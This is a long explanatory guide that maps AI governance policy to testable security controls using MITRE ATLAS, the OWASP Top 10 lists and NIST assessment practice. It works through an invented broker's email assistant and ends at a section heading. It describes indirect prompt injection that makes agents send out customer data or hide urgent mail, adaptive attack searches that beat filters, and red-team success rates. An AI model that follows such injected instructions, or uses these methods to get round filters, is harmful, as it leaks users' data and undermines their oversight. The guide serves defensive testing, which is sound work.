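# Turning AI governance policies into testable security controls with MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP catalogues

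## Policies, controls, tests and the threat catalogues

An AI governance policy is a law, standard or internal rule that sets requirements for an AI system, such as resisting manipulation or having no more access than its job requires. Such policies seldom include a way to check whether a system meets these requirements. Computer security teams have long handled this problem by restating each requirement as a specific safeguard, testing the safeguard and recording the result. For AI systems, public catalogues of attacks and weaknesses can help teams restate the requirements. Two of the best known are ATLAS, which the American non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains, and the Top 10 lists of OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security.

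### From a policy sentence to evidence

The routine is easiest to see in an example that doesn't involve AI. Suppose a company's security policy includes the sentence "Staff accounts must have strong passwords." This is a policy statement, which sets a requirement without specifying how to check that it is met. Two auditors could disagree in good faith about whether "Winter2026!" is strong, because the policy doesn't define the word.

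A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard meant to make the policy statement true. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a large catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and Aerospace Corporation's *IA-5(1)* reproduces its entry on passwords. That control replaces the word "strong" with several narrower requirements, each of which is either met or not. The organisation keeps a list of commonly used, expected or compromised passwords, and updates it at an interval it chooses and whenever it suspects a compromise. When a user picks a password, the system checks it against the list. The system sends passwords only over encrypted channels and stores them in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. A user who recovers a lost account must choose a new password immediately.

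A control test is a repeatable procedure that exercises the control and returns pass or fail. For the list check, a tester might open a trial account, try to set a hundred passwords from the list, and then try ten long random ones that are not on it. The pass criterion could be that the system refuses all hundred and accepts all ten. Without the ten random passwords, a broken system that refused everything would pass. The tester has to set the criterion beforehand, because anyone who sees 97 refusals will be tempted to count that as a pass.

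The tester keeps the version of the list, the date, and a log of each attempt with the system's response as evidence, in enough detail for another person to check the result. A pass supports only the claim that the list check worked on that system on that day. Staff may still write their passwords on sticky notes, for example. The risk that remains once the controls are in place is called residual risk, and somebody has to accept it or pay to reduce it.

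Even for passwords, NIST leaves part of the pass criterion to the organisation being assessed. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a NIST guide for companies that handle sensitive government data, splits the password requirement into ten statements, which an assessor judges one by one. Eight concern the safeguards. The other two concern whether the organisation has filled in blanks in the requirement, which NIST calls "organization-defined parameters", by defining how often it updates the list and what its rules are on password composition and complexity. As the statements are worded, a company that chose to update its list every five years, and did so, would satisfy both the one about having an interval and the one about keeping to it.

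Each finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". An assessor who cannot get enough information to decide also records "other than satisfied", so missing evidence counts against the organisation.

### Examine, interview, test

SP 800-53A, the companion volume to the control catalogue, contains the assessment procedures for US federal systems. NIST published the fifth revision in January 2022 (NIST, 2022) and updated both the volume and the catalogue in August 2025 (NIST, 2025). SP 800-53A allows assessors to gather evidence in three ways.

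Examining means reviewing, inspecting or analysing something, such as a policy, a configuration or a set of audit records. Interviewing means talking to the people responsible, which NIST notes may also lead the assessor to the evidence. NIST defines testing as exercising something under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour.

In the password example, an assessor who examines reads the password policy and checks that the setting to block common passwords is switched on. An assessor who interviews asks the administrator, who confirms it. But suppose the company's mobile app creates accounts through an older service that never checks passwords against the blocked list. The policy and the setting are both correct, and the administrator is telling the truth as far as anyone knows. Only trying to set a blocked password from the mobile app reveals the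 fault. Examining and interviewing provide evidence about descriptions of the control, or about its parts when they are not running. Testing lets the assessor observe the control in operation, so a control test in the sense used here has to include it.

The other two methods are still needed. Change records will show whether someone updated the list on schedule last year, which a login attempt can't establish, and a tester needs to read the design first to know that the mobile app exists. But Ross and Pillitteri's guide for NIST sets no expectation about how many methods an assessment must use, and leaves the organisation to choose those that suffice. A finding of "satisfied" can therefore rest on documents and interviews, without any testing. Anyone who relies on such a finding should check which method produced it.

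The guide's test entries also give little detail. For passwords, the entry lists only the object to test, which is any mechanism that supports or implements password management. It supplies no test inputs, but assessors manage without them because they already know the common ways attackers guess passwords. With a language model, or a fraud detector trained on customer data, a competent tester may not know where to begin. A threat catalogue can provide a starting point because it is a maintained list of attacks or weaknesses, each with a stable identifier.

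### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE built it with Microsoft and others as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in 2020, and relaunched it under its present name in 2021. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave on ordinary company networks.

The columns of the ATLAS matrix are sixteen tactics, the goals an adversary has at successive stages of an attack. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders, counts fourteen that come from ATT&CK, including Initial Access, Persistence and Exfiltration. ATLAS shares these because an intruder moving towards an AI system behaves much like any other intruder. The other two are specific to ATLAS. AI Model Access covers how an adversary gets to the model, from sending it queries to holding its weights, the numbers that training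 produced. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

Each tactic contains techniques, which describe different ways to reach the tactic's goal. Prompt injection (AML.T0051), for example, is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Tactics have identifiers of the form AML.TA0008, and three further digits after a technique's number mark a sub-technique, a narrower variant. Identifiers are useful because names can change. In September 2025 MITRE renamed the technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", and a test plan that had used only the old name would no longer have matched a technique in ATLAS.

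ATLAS also lists mitigations, each describing a type of defence and linked to the techniques it hinders. One mitigation is to limit the number and rate of queries a user can send to a model, which makes it harder to copy the model by querying it. The right limit depends on the system, and ATLAS leaves the operator to set it.

Case studies show how the techniques have been used in practice. CyberDefenders describes a 2020 case in which Microsoft's red team (people who attack a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses) targeted an internal model that approved or refused requests for cloud resources. Without attacking the code, they queried the model until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, and gave those inputs to the real model, which then approved requests it should have refused. In ATLAS terms, the steps are model access, proxy model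 creation and evasion. A company with a similar system can check whether it would have noticed each step.

Not every technique has a history like that. Since September 2025 ATLAS data has therefore included a maturity label, which grades the evidence that an attack works. The definitions are in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), its changelog:

- "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
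- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

Microsoft's exercise is the kind of evidence that supports the label "demonstrated". Tay is closer to "realized". It was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users, and in 2016 they taught it to be abusive and the company withdrew it within about a day. The labels help a team choose which tests to run when it has forty candidates and time for ten. They are a poor guide to difficulty, though, because a technique that has only worked in a laboratory may be easy to repeat. They also don't show whether any mitigation stops the technique.

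Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now releases ATLAS updates monthly. They also report that Secure AI, a project MITRE began in 2024 with companies such as Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Much of the new material concerns agents, AI systems that use tools and take actions with little supervision. The September 2025 release added fifteen techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all of them about agents or the data stores that AI systems search. The new techniques include poisoning an agent's memory and stealing data through the tools it can call.

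Published counts of the techniques in ATLAS differ, mostly because they cover different releases or because some include sub-techniques. MITRE (2021) counted 30 techniques at the launch, and its changelog for September 2025 has 66. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS*, a page in the company's registry of frameworks, gives 84 for version 5.4.0. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of MITRE's data file for the release of 27 May 2026, has 101. EC-Council, a certification body, gives 170, which includes sub-techniques. CyberDefenders gives about 101 techniques for the May release without sub-techniques and about 170 with them.

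| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.4.0 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05 (May 2026) | 101 | about 70 | 35 | 57 |

The catalogue has a new release every month, so it has probably grown again by now. A claim to have tested "half of ATLAS" is meaningless without a version number and a counting rule.

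### The OWASP Top 10 lists

OWASP made its name with a list of the ten most serious risks in web applications, and has since applied the format to AI. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built around large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The third edition came out in early August 2026. Each entry is a risk category, which groups related weaknesses under one name. SC Media, in an article produced together with the OWASP project, lists the ten in this order:

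| Identifier | Risk category | What is weak |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | Prompt injection | An attacker's text can override the instructions of the operator or user |
| LLM02:2026 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application can reveal personal or confidential data |
| LLM03:2026 | Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| LLM04:2026 | Supply chain | Models, data or add-ons from third parties may carry flaws or hidden changes |
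| LLM05:2026 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker can corrupt what the model learns from, or the model itself |
| LLM06:2026 | Unbounded consumption | Users can run up computing costs or exhaust the service |
| LLM07:2026 | Misinformation | People or other systems act on false output |
| LLM08:2026 | Hidden context exposure | Users can draw out system prompts, tool descriptions or policy text |
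| LLM09:2026 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer let attackers plant or extract content |
| LLM10:2026 | Improper output handling | Other software accepts the model's output without checking it |

The year belongs to the identifier, because numbers move between editions: LLM07 was system prompt leakage in 2025 and is misinformation now.

The "search layer" in LLM09 finds documents relevant to a question and passes them to the model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). SC Media notes that when several customers share one such system, an attacker may be able to infer things about another customer's documents even though the login controls work. OWASP advises assuming that users will discover hidden context, keeping passwords and other secrets out of it, and never making it the only barrier that enforces a permission. This advice is unusually close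 to a control because a reviewer can open a system prompt and look for a password in it.

The advice also reflects the outlook of the whole edition. As Cyber Security News summarises it, developers should stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and should build the surrounding application so that a fooled model does limited damage. This approach suits testers because they can test a permission check in ordinary software much as they would test the banned-password list, whereas whether a model will resist every possible trick is an open-ended question.

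The order of the ten comes mostly from a vote. Earlier editions relied entirely on the judgement of practitioners. ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the project's co-chair Steve Wilson, reports that for 2026 the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The project built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639, or 86 per cent, had enough detail to sort. Cyber Security News reports that the vote counted for roughly 75 per cent and the incident data for 25. In its own announcement, OWASP (2026) gives no weights and says only that the project tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents, so the split is best treated as approximate.

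The vote and the incident record did not always agree. Prompt injection kept first place, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the record contains relatively few cases of it. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh, and Invicti, which sells security testing tools, notes that it ranked far higher in the record than in the vote. If the reported weights are right, neither outcome is surprising, since a category that tops the vote can rank low in the incident record and still come first.

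It is hard to tell whether the experts' ranking or the incident record deserves more trust. Public databases collect what people notice and report. A chatbot that invents a court case embarrasses someone in public, whereas a successful prompt injection against a company's internal assistant may never be disclosed or even detected. This could explain why few prompt injections are on record, but the same explanation would fit any risk that experts overrate. The evidence is stronger for excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. In a comment that OWASP published with its announcement, Michael Bargury of the agent-security company Zenity identifies it as the risk on which experts and incidents agree most clearly. Zenity has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also helped MITRE write the agent techniques of September 2025, so agreement between the two catalogues about agents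 is not wholly independent.

The ranking describes the field as a whole. A company whose chatbot has no tools and no private data faces little risk from the third entry, regardless of its rank.

OWASP published a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025, with identifiers from ASI01 to ASI10. Its entries are agent goal hijack; tool misuse and exploitation; identity and privilege abuse; agentic supply chain vulnerabilities; unexpected code execution; memory and context poisoning; insecure communication between agents; cascading failures; exploitation of the trust that people place in agents; and rogue agents. Several of these are specific forms of what the LLM list calls "excessive agency". An agent that misuses a tool it is authorized to use needs a different safeguard and a different test from one that acts under an administrator's identity. The 2026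 LLM list maps its entries to the corresponding ones in the agentic list, and to ATLAS and other outside frameworks.

### Attacks, weaknesses and the missing threshold

ATLAS classifies an incident by what the attacker did, while the OWASP list classifies it by the weaknesses involved. For example, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant reads the inbox. The assistant follows the instructions and forwards a folder of invoices to the attacker. An analyst using ATLAS would record prompt injection (AML.T0051), then exfiltration through a tool that the agent could call. An analyst using the OWASP list would record that the assistant could not tell an instruction from a message (LLM01:2026) and that it had permission to send mail to strangers when its job was to summarise (LLM03:2026).

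The tests that follow differ as well. The ATLAS entries lead to a scripted attack in which the tester plants the email and checks what data leaves the organization. The OWASP entries lead first to a review of permissions, which in NIST's terms is mostly examination, and then perhaps to an attempt to make the assistant use a permission it should not have. A team would want both, since the assistant might pass the scripted test only because the email was clumsy, and a review might miss an undocumented route.

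Neither catalogue contains a pass criterion. OWASP's separate verification standard comes closer, with requirements that a tester can check one at a time, but the Top 10 is a list of risks with advice. For ATLAS, Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that run prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE plans to release these scripts publicly. Such scripts will save testers a good deal of work, but someone still has to decide what result counts as a pass.

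The password test needed little discussion of a threshold because the list check either rejects "Winter2026!" or accepts it, with the same result every time. A language model may ignore a hidden instruction nineteen times and follow it on the twentieth. Suppose a tester sends the email assistant 1,000 messages with hidden instructions and 12 succeed. ATLAS provides an identifier for the attack, and OWASP provides a reason why the assistant should never have had permission to forward the invoices. The organisation has to decide whether 12 in 1,000 is a pass, just as it decides how often to update its list of banned passwords, but with far less established practice to follow.

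## One policy sentence carried through to a test

Suppose the email assistant belongs to an insurance broker with 400 staff. It reads a staff member's inbox and the company's shared documents, answers questions about them, and can send messages from the staff member's account. The broker's AI policy includes the sentence "AI assistants must be protected against manipulation and must not disclose customer data."

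The broker is invented, but attacks of this kind are real. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers use hidden instructions to extract a company's data without any action by the user.

### Drawing the system

The security team starts by diagramming every source of text the model receives and every action it can take in response. The sources matter because, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains, agent developers generally combine their own instructions with the emails, files and web pages needed for a task in a single input, so nothing firmly separates instructions from data. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a part of NIST that was called the US AI Safety Institute when it released this study in January 2025.

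For each source of text, the team asks who could have written any part of it.

| Text that reaches the model | Who can write it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | The broker's developers | Yes |
| The request typed into the assistant | The logged-in staff member | Yes |
| Emails and attachments from outside | Anyone who has the address | No |
| Emails from colleagues | Colleagues, and anyone whose message they forward | No |
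| Shared documents | Staff, and customers whose text staff paste in | No |

The last two rows are easy to get wrong. If a claims handler pastes a customer's letter into a shared file, an internal document now contains an outsider's text, and the assistant will read it along with everything else.

The drawing also has to show every route by which data can leave the system. The obvious one is the sending tool, but a chat window that loads images from the web is another, because an image's web address can contain data, and loading the image sends that data to the server at that address. The broker's developers switch image loading off before testing begins, and the team notes this on the drawing.

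### Choosing what to test

Both halves of the policy sentence need a definition before anyone can test them. A claims handler who asks the assistant for a customer's phone number should get it, so "disclose" can't cover every case in which data leaves the document store. The team defines disclosure as customer data reaching anyone outside the company other than that customer. It defines manipulation as the assistant following instructions in untrusted text to do something the staff member didn't ask for. Neither definition follows from the policy, so the compliance officer has to approve both.

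The team selects three techniques from ATLAS: prompt injection (AML.T0051), data leakage from a language model, and AI Agent Tool Invocation, which is included because the attacker needs the sending tool. The prompt injection is indirect, meaning that the attacker places instructions in an email or document instead of typing them to the model. The team leaves out techniques for copying a model, because the broker rents a commercial one that anyone else can rent, and for poisoning an agent's memory, because this assistant keeps nothing between sessions.

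The OWASP list is short enough to go through completely.

| Category (2026 edition) | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | Test | Untrusted text reaches the model |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | Test | The inbox and documents contain customer data |
| LLM03 Excessive agency | Test | The assistant can send messages |
| LLM04 Supply chain | Purchasing review | The broker buys the model and the filter |
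| LLM05 Data and model poisoning | Purchasing review | The broker doesn't train the model |
| LLM06 Unbounded consumption | Leave out | Another policy covers cost |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Leave out | Another policy covers accuracy |
| LLM08 Hidden context exposure | Examine only | A reviewer read the system prompt and found no secrets |
| LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | Separate test | Document search must respect each person's access rights |
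| LLM10 Improper output handling | Examine only | The chat window shows plain text and loads nothing |

The reasons for excluding attacks are worth the ten minutes they take to write down, because several will stop being true. If the vendor adds a memory feature in a routine update, the next tester can see at once that the reason for excluding memory poisoning no longer applies.

### Two controls

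A control can prevent a violation or detect one. The team's draft of the preventive control reads: "A filter screens every email and document for embedded instructions before the model reads it. The model treats whatever passes the filter as material to report on and never as instructions to follow." A company could build this control entirely from commercial products.

For the detective control, the team adds 50 invented customers to the document store, each with a reference number that appears nowhere else. The mail server checks every outgoing message for those numbers and, if it finds one, alerts the security team within five minutes. False alarms should be rare, since no genuine message would mention these people. The control will miss leaks that involve only real customers and leaks in which the attacker has told the assistant to disguise the numbers.

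The detective control is easy to test. The testers send 20 messages that contain the numbers and 20 that don't, and expect exactly 20 alerts. The preventive control depends on the model, so its test needs a fuller record.

### The test record

| Field | Entry for the preventive control |
|---|---|
| Precondition | A copy of the assistant with the same model version, system prompt, filter, settings and tools as the live one; a mailbox of ordinary messages; a sending tool that delivers to a trap |
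| Class of input | Indirect prompt injection: an email, attachment or document with instructions to send customer data to an outside address |
| Violation | The assistant calls the sending tool with an outside recipient and a message that includes any customer's data |
| Trials | 300 different inputs, each in a new session, while the assistant performs an ordinary task; then 100 ordinary tasks without an attack |
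| Pass criterion | No violations in the 300, and at least 95 of the 100 ordinary tasks done correctly |
| Evidence | Every input, the full log of tool calls, version numbers, date, and the script that counted violations |
| Retest when | The model, system prompt, filter or tools change; a new ATLAS release adds a relevant technique; a real incident occurs; or three months pass |

The 100 ordinary tasks are included to detect an assistant that refuses to open any email. They serve the same purpose as the ten random passwords in the password test.

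The definition of a violation is based on the scoring rules of a large public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In most scenarios, a program compared the agent's tool calls with the attacker's intended harmful action. A separate judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it concealed the attack, and the attack had to score above 7 to count as successful. The organisers chose that threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

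The broker needs only the program, because a leak counts even if the assistant later admits to it, and a program returns the same result for the same log every time.

The evidence field requires every input because a percentage alone is hard to check later. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cautions that an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, applies to one session and may not be reproducible. It also recommends attacks that suit the application's domain, which for the broker means messages that look like claims and renewals.

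### What a clean run proves

Suppose the broker runs the 300 trials and counts no violations. If the trials are independent and such messages succeed at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 4.9%, so a system with a true rate of 1% or more would show no violations less than one time in twenty. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. In general, after *n* trials with no violations, this bound is roughly 3/*n*.

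An attacker can send 100 emails in an afternoon for free. At a true success rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The broker could therefore pass its own test and still be more likely than not to lose data to such an attacker.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
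| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The broker should use the last column to choose the number of trials. If it wants to keep a persistent attacker's chances at about one in ten, it needs 3,000 clean trials, rather than the 300 that someone chose because they fitted into a week.

A criterion of zero violations can also fail acceptable systems. An assistant with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a violation. Teams that fail this way will be tempted to rerun the test, but a system at exactly 1% passes about one run in twenty, so five runs give it a 22% chance of passing at least once. The record should therefore state that the test can't be rerun unless something in the system has changed. Alternatively, the team can decide beforehand to allow one violation, which raises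 the number of trials needed for the same 1% bound from 299 to 473.

The 12 successes in 1,000 messages from the earlier example give an observed rate of 1.2% and an upper bound of about 1.9%, so the assistant in that example fails any criterion of 1%.

### Attackers who adapt

These calculations assume that each attempt is an independent draw from the same pool of messages. That assumption fails if the testers' 300 messages are rewordings of ten ideas. They then have something closer to ten trials, and ten clean trials give an upper bound of 26%. Using more varied messages would make the attempts more independent.

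A bigger problem is that attackers adapt. The rate *p* is an average over the messages the testers wrote, and an attacker has no reason to choose from those. An attacker will change an email that fails and reuse wording that works. Each attempt then depends on the earlier ones, so the 63% no longer describes an attacker's real chances.

CAISI's study shows how large the difference can be. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, a free test environment from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data containing an attack meant to make it do something harmful. The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which was then among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time.

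CAISI then organised a red-team exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The testers developed new attacks against this model on a random subset of the office tasks and measured them on the office tasks they had held back, so the results can't be explained by fitting the attacks to a few examples. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The model is now old, so 81% is not an estimate of the current rate. But both figures describe the same model in the same environment, and a company that had stopped after the first test would have underestimated its exposure by a factor of seven.

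In CAISI's tests of plain repetition, the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain. The tasks must therefore have differed greatly, with attempts at some rarely succeeding however often the testers tried. The formula can overstate an attacker's chances as well as understate them.

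The 57% average also combined very different harms. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to download and run a malicious script, which often succeeded and would have given the attacker a foothold on the user's computer. The broker should count violations separately by what leaked, because leaking one customer's renewal date is less harmful than leaking the whole customer list.

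The CAISI exercise tested a single model, whereas *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from a model. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in the strongest settings, full knowledge of the defence. Their attacks all follow one loop: propose candidate attacks, score how close each comes to working, and use the best to produce the next batch. They ran versions of the loop based on gradients (which use the model's internal calculations), reinforcement learning, and a search in which a language model rewrites promising attacks. They also held an online competition with more than 500 people.

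Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which reword or rearrange the prompt, had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search got past both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%.

The results for filters are directly relevant to the broker's draft control. The search got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful messages looked like routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have stopped much genuine mail. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against careless or opportunistic attackers.

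The success rate of an attacker who searches can't be compared with a success rate per email, because the search tries many candidates against a target before it counts as a success or a failure. It also often gets feedback that an outsider wouldn't see, such as the filter's confidence score. The broker's real attackers probably have less information. But the human competitors also had limited information and feedback, and on a subset of the scenarios they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison is uneven because it sets five hundred people against one algorithm, but a company with a public email address could realistically face that many attackers.

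The broker therefore adds a second stage to the test record. A skilled tester who knows the filter, the system prompt and the tools gets five working days to cause one violation, and logs every attempt. The stage passes if the tester causes no violation. A pass shows that five days of effort by a competent person with inside knowledge did not get through, but it does not give a percentage. Nasr and colleagues hold that testing can never prove a defence robust and can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

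The 300 fixed messages still have a smaller use, as a quick check that an update hasn't undone an earlier fix, but even for that it matters where they came from. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model (one anyone can download), and had failed on every closed model they tried. A broker that runs those 95 against one of the same closed models should expect almost no violations, because the researchers chose attacks that had already failed on it.

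Attacks that beat a strong model are more informative than those that beat a weak one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat strong models tended to work on weaker ones too, but attacks that beat weak models did not carry over to strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues offer to run their full set of 2,679 attacks for others on request.

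### Rates published in 2026

Current models resist prompt injection far better than the one CAISI tested in 2025. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and roughly 3% succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do, and this raised the rates. But an attack usually counted only if the agent's reply also hid it, so the rates leave out harmful actions that the user would have noticed.

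Developers report similar tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results from August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator's instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, the kind the broker faces. In October, according to Cross, OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness to indirect attacks for GPT-6 Sol, meaning 2.87% got through.

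VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for an agent that operates a web browser. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the results for a later model and both models' scores on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition.

| Model | Test | Attacker's success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
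| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, safeguards off | 31.5% of attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, safeguards on | 0.5% of attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

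Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

Each company used its own attacks and its own way of counting attempts, so the rows can't be used to rank the two. The two rates for Opus 4.8 with its browser are for the same model and differ only because of the safeguards around it. VentureBeat adds that with safeguards on and the model's extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. The precondition in the broker's test record requires the live system's settings because, without them, a result for "Claude Opus 4.8" could be anything from 0 to 31.5%.

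The 0% for Opus 5 reflects no failures in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are varied enough to count as independent, the shortcut applies and gives an upper bound of about 2.3% of scenarios. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

New attackers also keep appearing. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on office workflows, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. As an AI security company, PromptArmor benefits from finding such vulnerabilities, but a working attack is fairly easy to check.

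The broker can also use these rates to check its own test. Suppose its assistant runs on GPT-6 Sol and its 300 messages are as effective as OpenAI's. At a success rate of 2.87% per message, all 300 would fail in only about one run in 6,000. If the broker does get that result, either its filter is stopping many of the attacks or its messages are weaker than OpenAI's. The broker should rule out weaker messages first. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are rates within its own test environments, not the probability of a breach in production, so the comparison is rough, though it requires no extra testing.

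### A permission that holds when the model is fooled

So far the broker has been testing whether the model refuses. The alternative, favoured in the 2026 OWASP list, is to restrict what a manipulated model can do. NIST covered both approaches in a Federal Register notice (2026). It listed least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its job requires, among established cybersecurity practices. It listed instruction hierarchy, in which developers train a model to rank its operator's instructions above text it processes during a task, among the novel ones.

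The team rewrites its preventive control accordingly: "The mail service delivers messages from the assistant only to company addresses. It saves any message to an outside address as a draft, which the staff member must open and send." The mail service is ordinary software whose rules the model cannot change.

To test this, the team leaves the model out. A tester calls the mail service directly with the assistant's credentials, as if an attacker had complete control of the model, and tries each route to the outside:

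- an outside address as the main recipient, in the copy field and in the blind copy field
- a company mailing list that has outside members
- a company address that forwards its mail automatically
- a domain that differs from the company's by one letter
- a calendar invitation with text in it

The service passes if it delivers none of these outside the company and still delivers 20 ordinary internal messages. As with the banned-password list, one trial per route is enough until somebody changes the code or the settings, and no upper bound is necessary. A more cleverly worded email would not help an attacker get past the check, because the check does not depend on the wording that fooled the model.

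This test can mislead mainly when the drawing leaves out a route. If the assistant can also share a document by link and nobody drew that route, the mail service will pass every trial while data leaves through the link. The team can reduce this risk by listing every tool the assistant's credentials can reach, a tedious but finite task.

The new control takes some staff time, since staff must now send outside messages themselves. It does much to enforce "must not disclose customer data" but much less to enforce "protected against manipulation". In one scenario in the competition, a hidden instruction made an assistant mark an urgent email about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. This sends no data outside the company and exceeds no permission, because marking mail as read is part of the assistant's job. The broker still depends on the model and the filter to prevent such harms,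 so it keeps the 300 trials and the five-day attack, and widens the definition of a violation to include actions inside the mailbox.

The other gap is that a manipulated assistant can write a plausible draft to an outside address, and a busy claims handler may send it unread. The team could measure how often this happens by planting such drafts, with management's consent, and counting how many people send them. Until it does, the record lists drafts sent unread as an unmeasured residual risk, and the head of claims has to decide whether to accept that risk or stop the assistant from writing to outside addresses.

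## US federal controls: MITRE's SAFE-AI and NIST's overlays

The broker's team had to write its own controls, but a US federal agency with the same assistant would start from a list of existing ones. Federal agencies generally manage security through NIST's Risk Management Framework, which has seven steps: prepare, categorise the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system to operate, and monitor it. The controls come from SP 800-53, the catalogue that supplied the password example. To secure an AI system, an agency therefore has to work out which of these controls hinder which AI attacks.

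Two projects have tried to do that work once for everybody. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) matches forty threats to existing controls. NIST began its overlays a few months later and hasn't finished them.

### What the catalogue already contains

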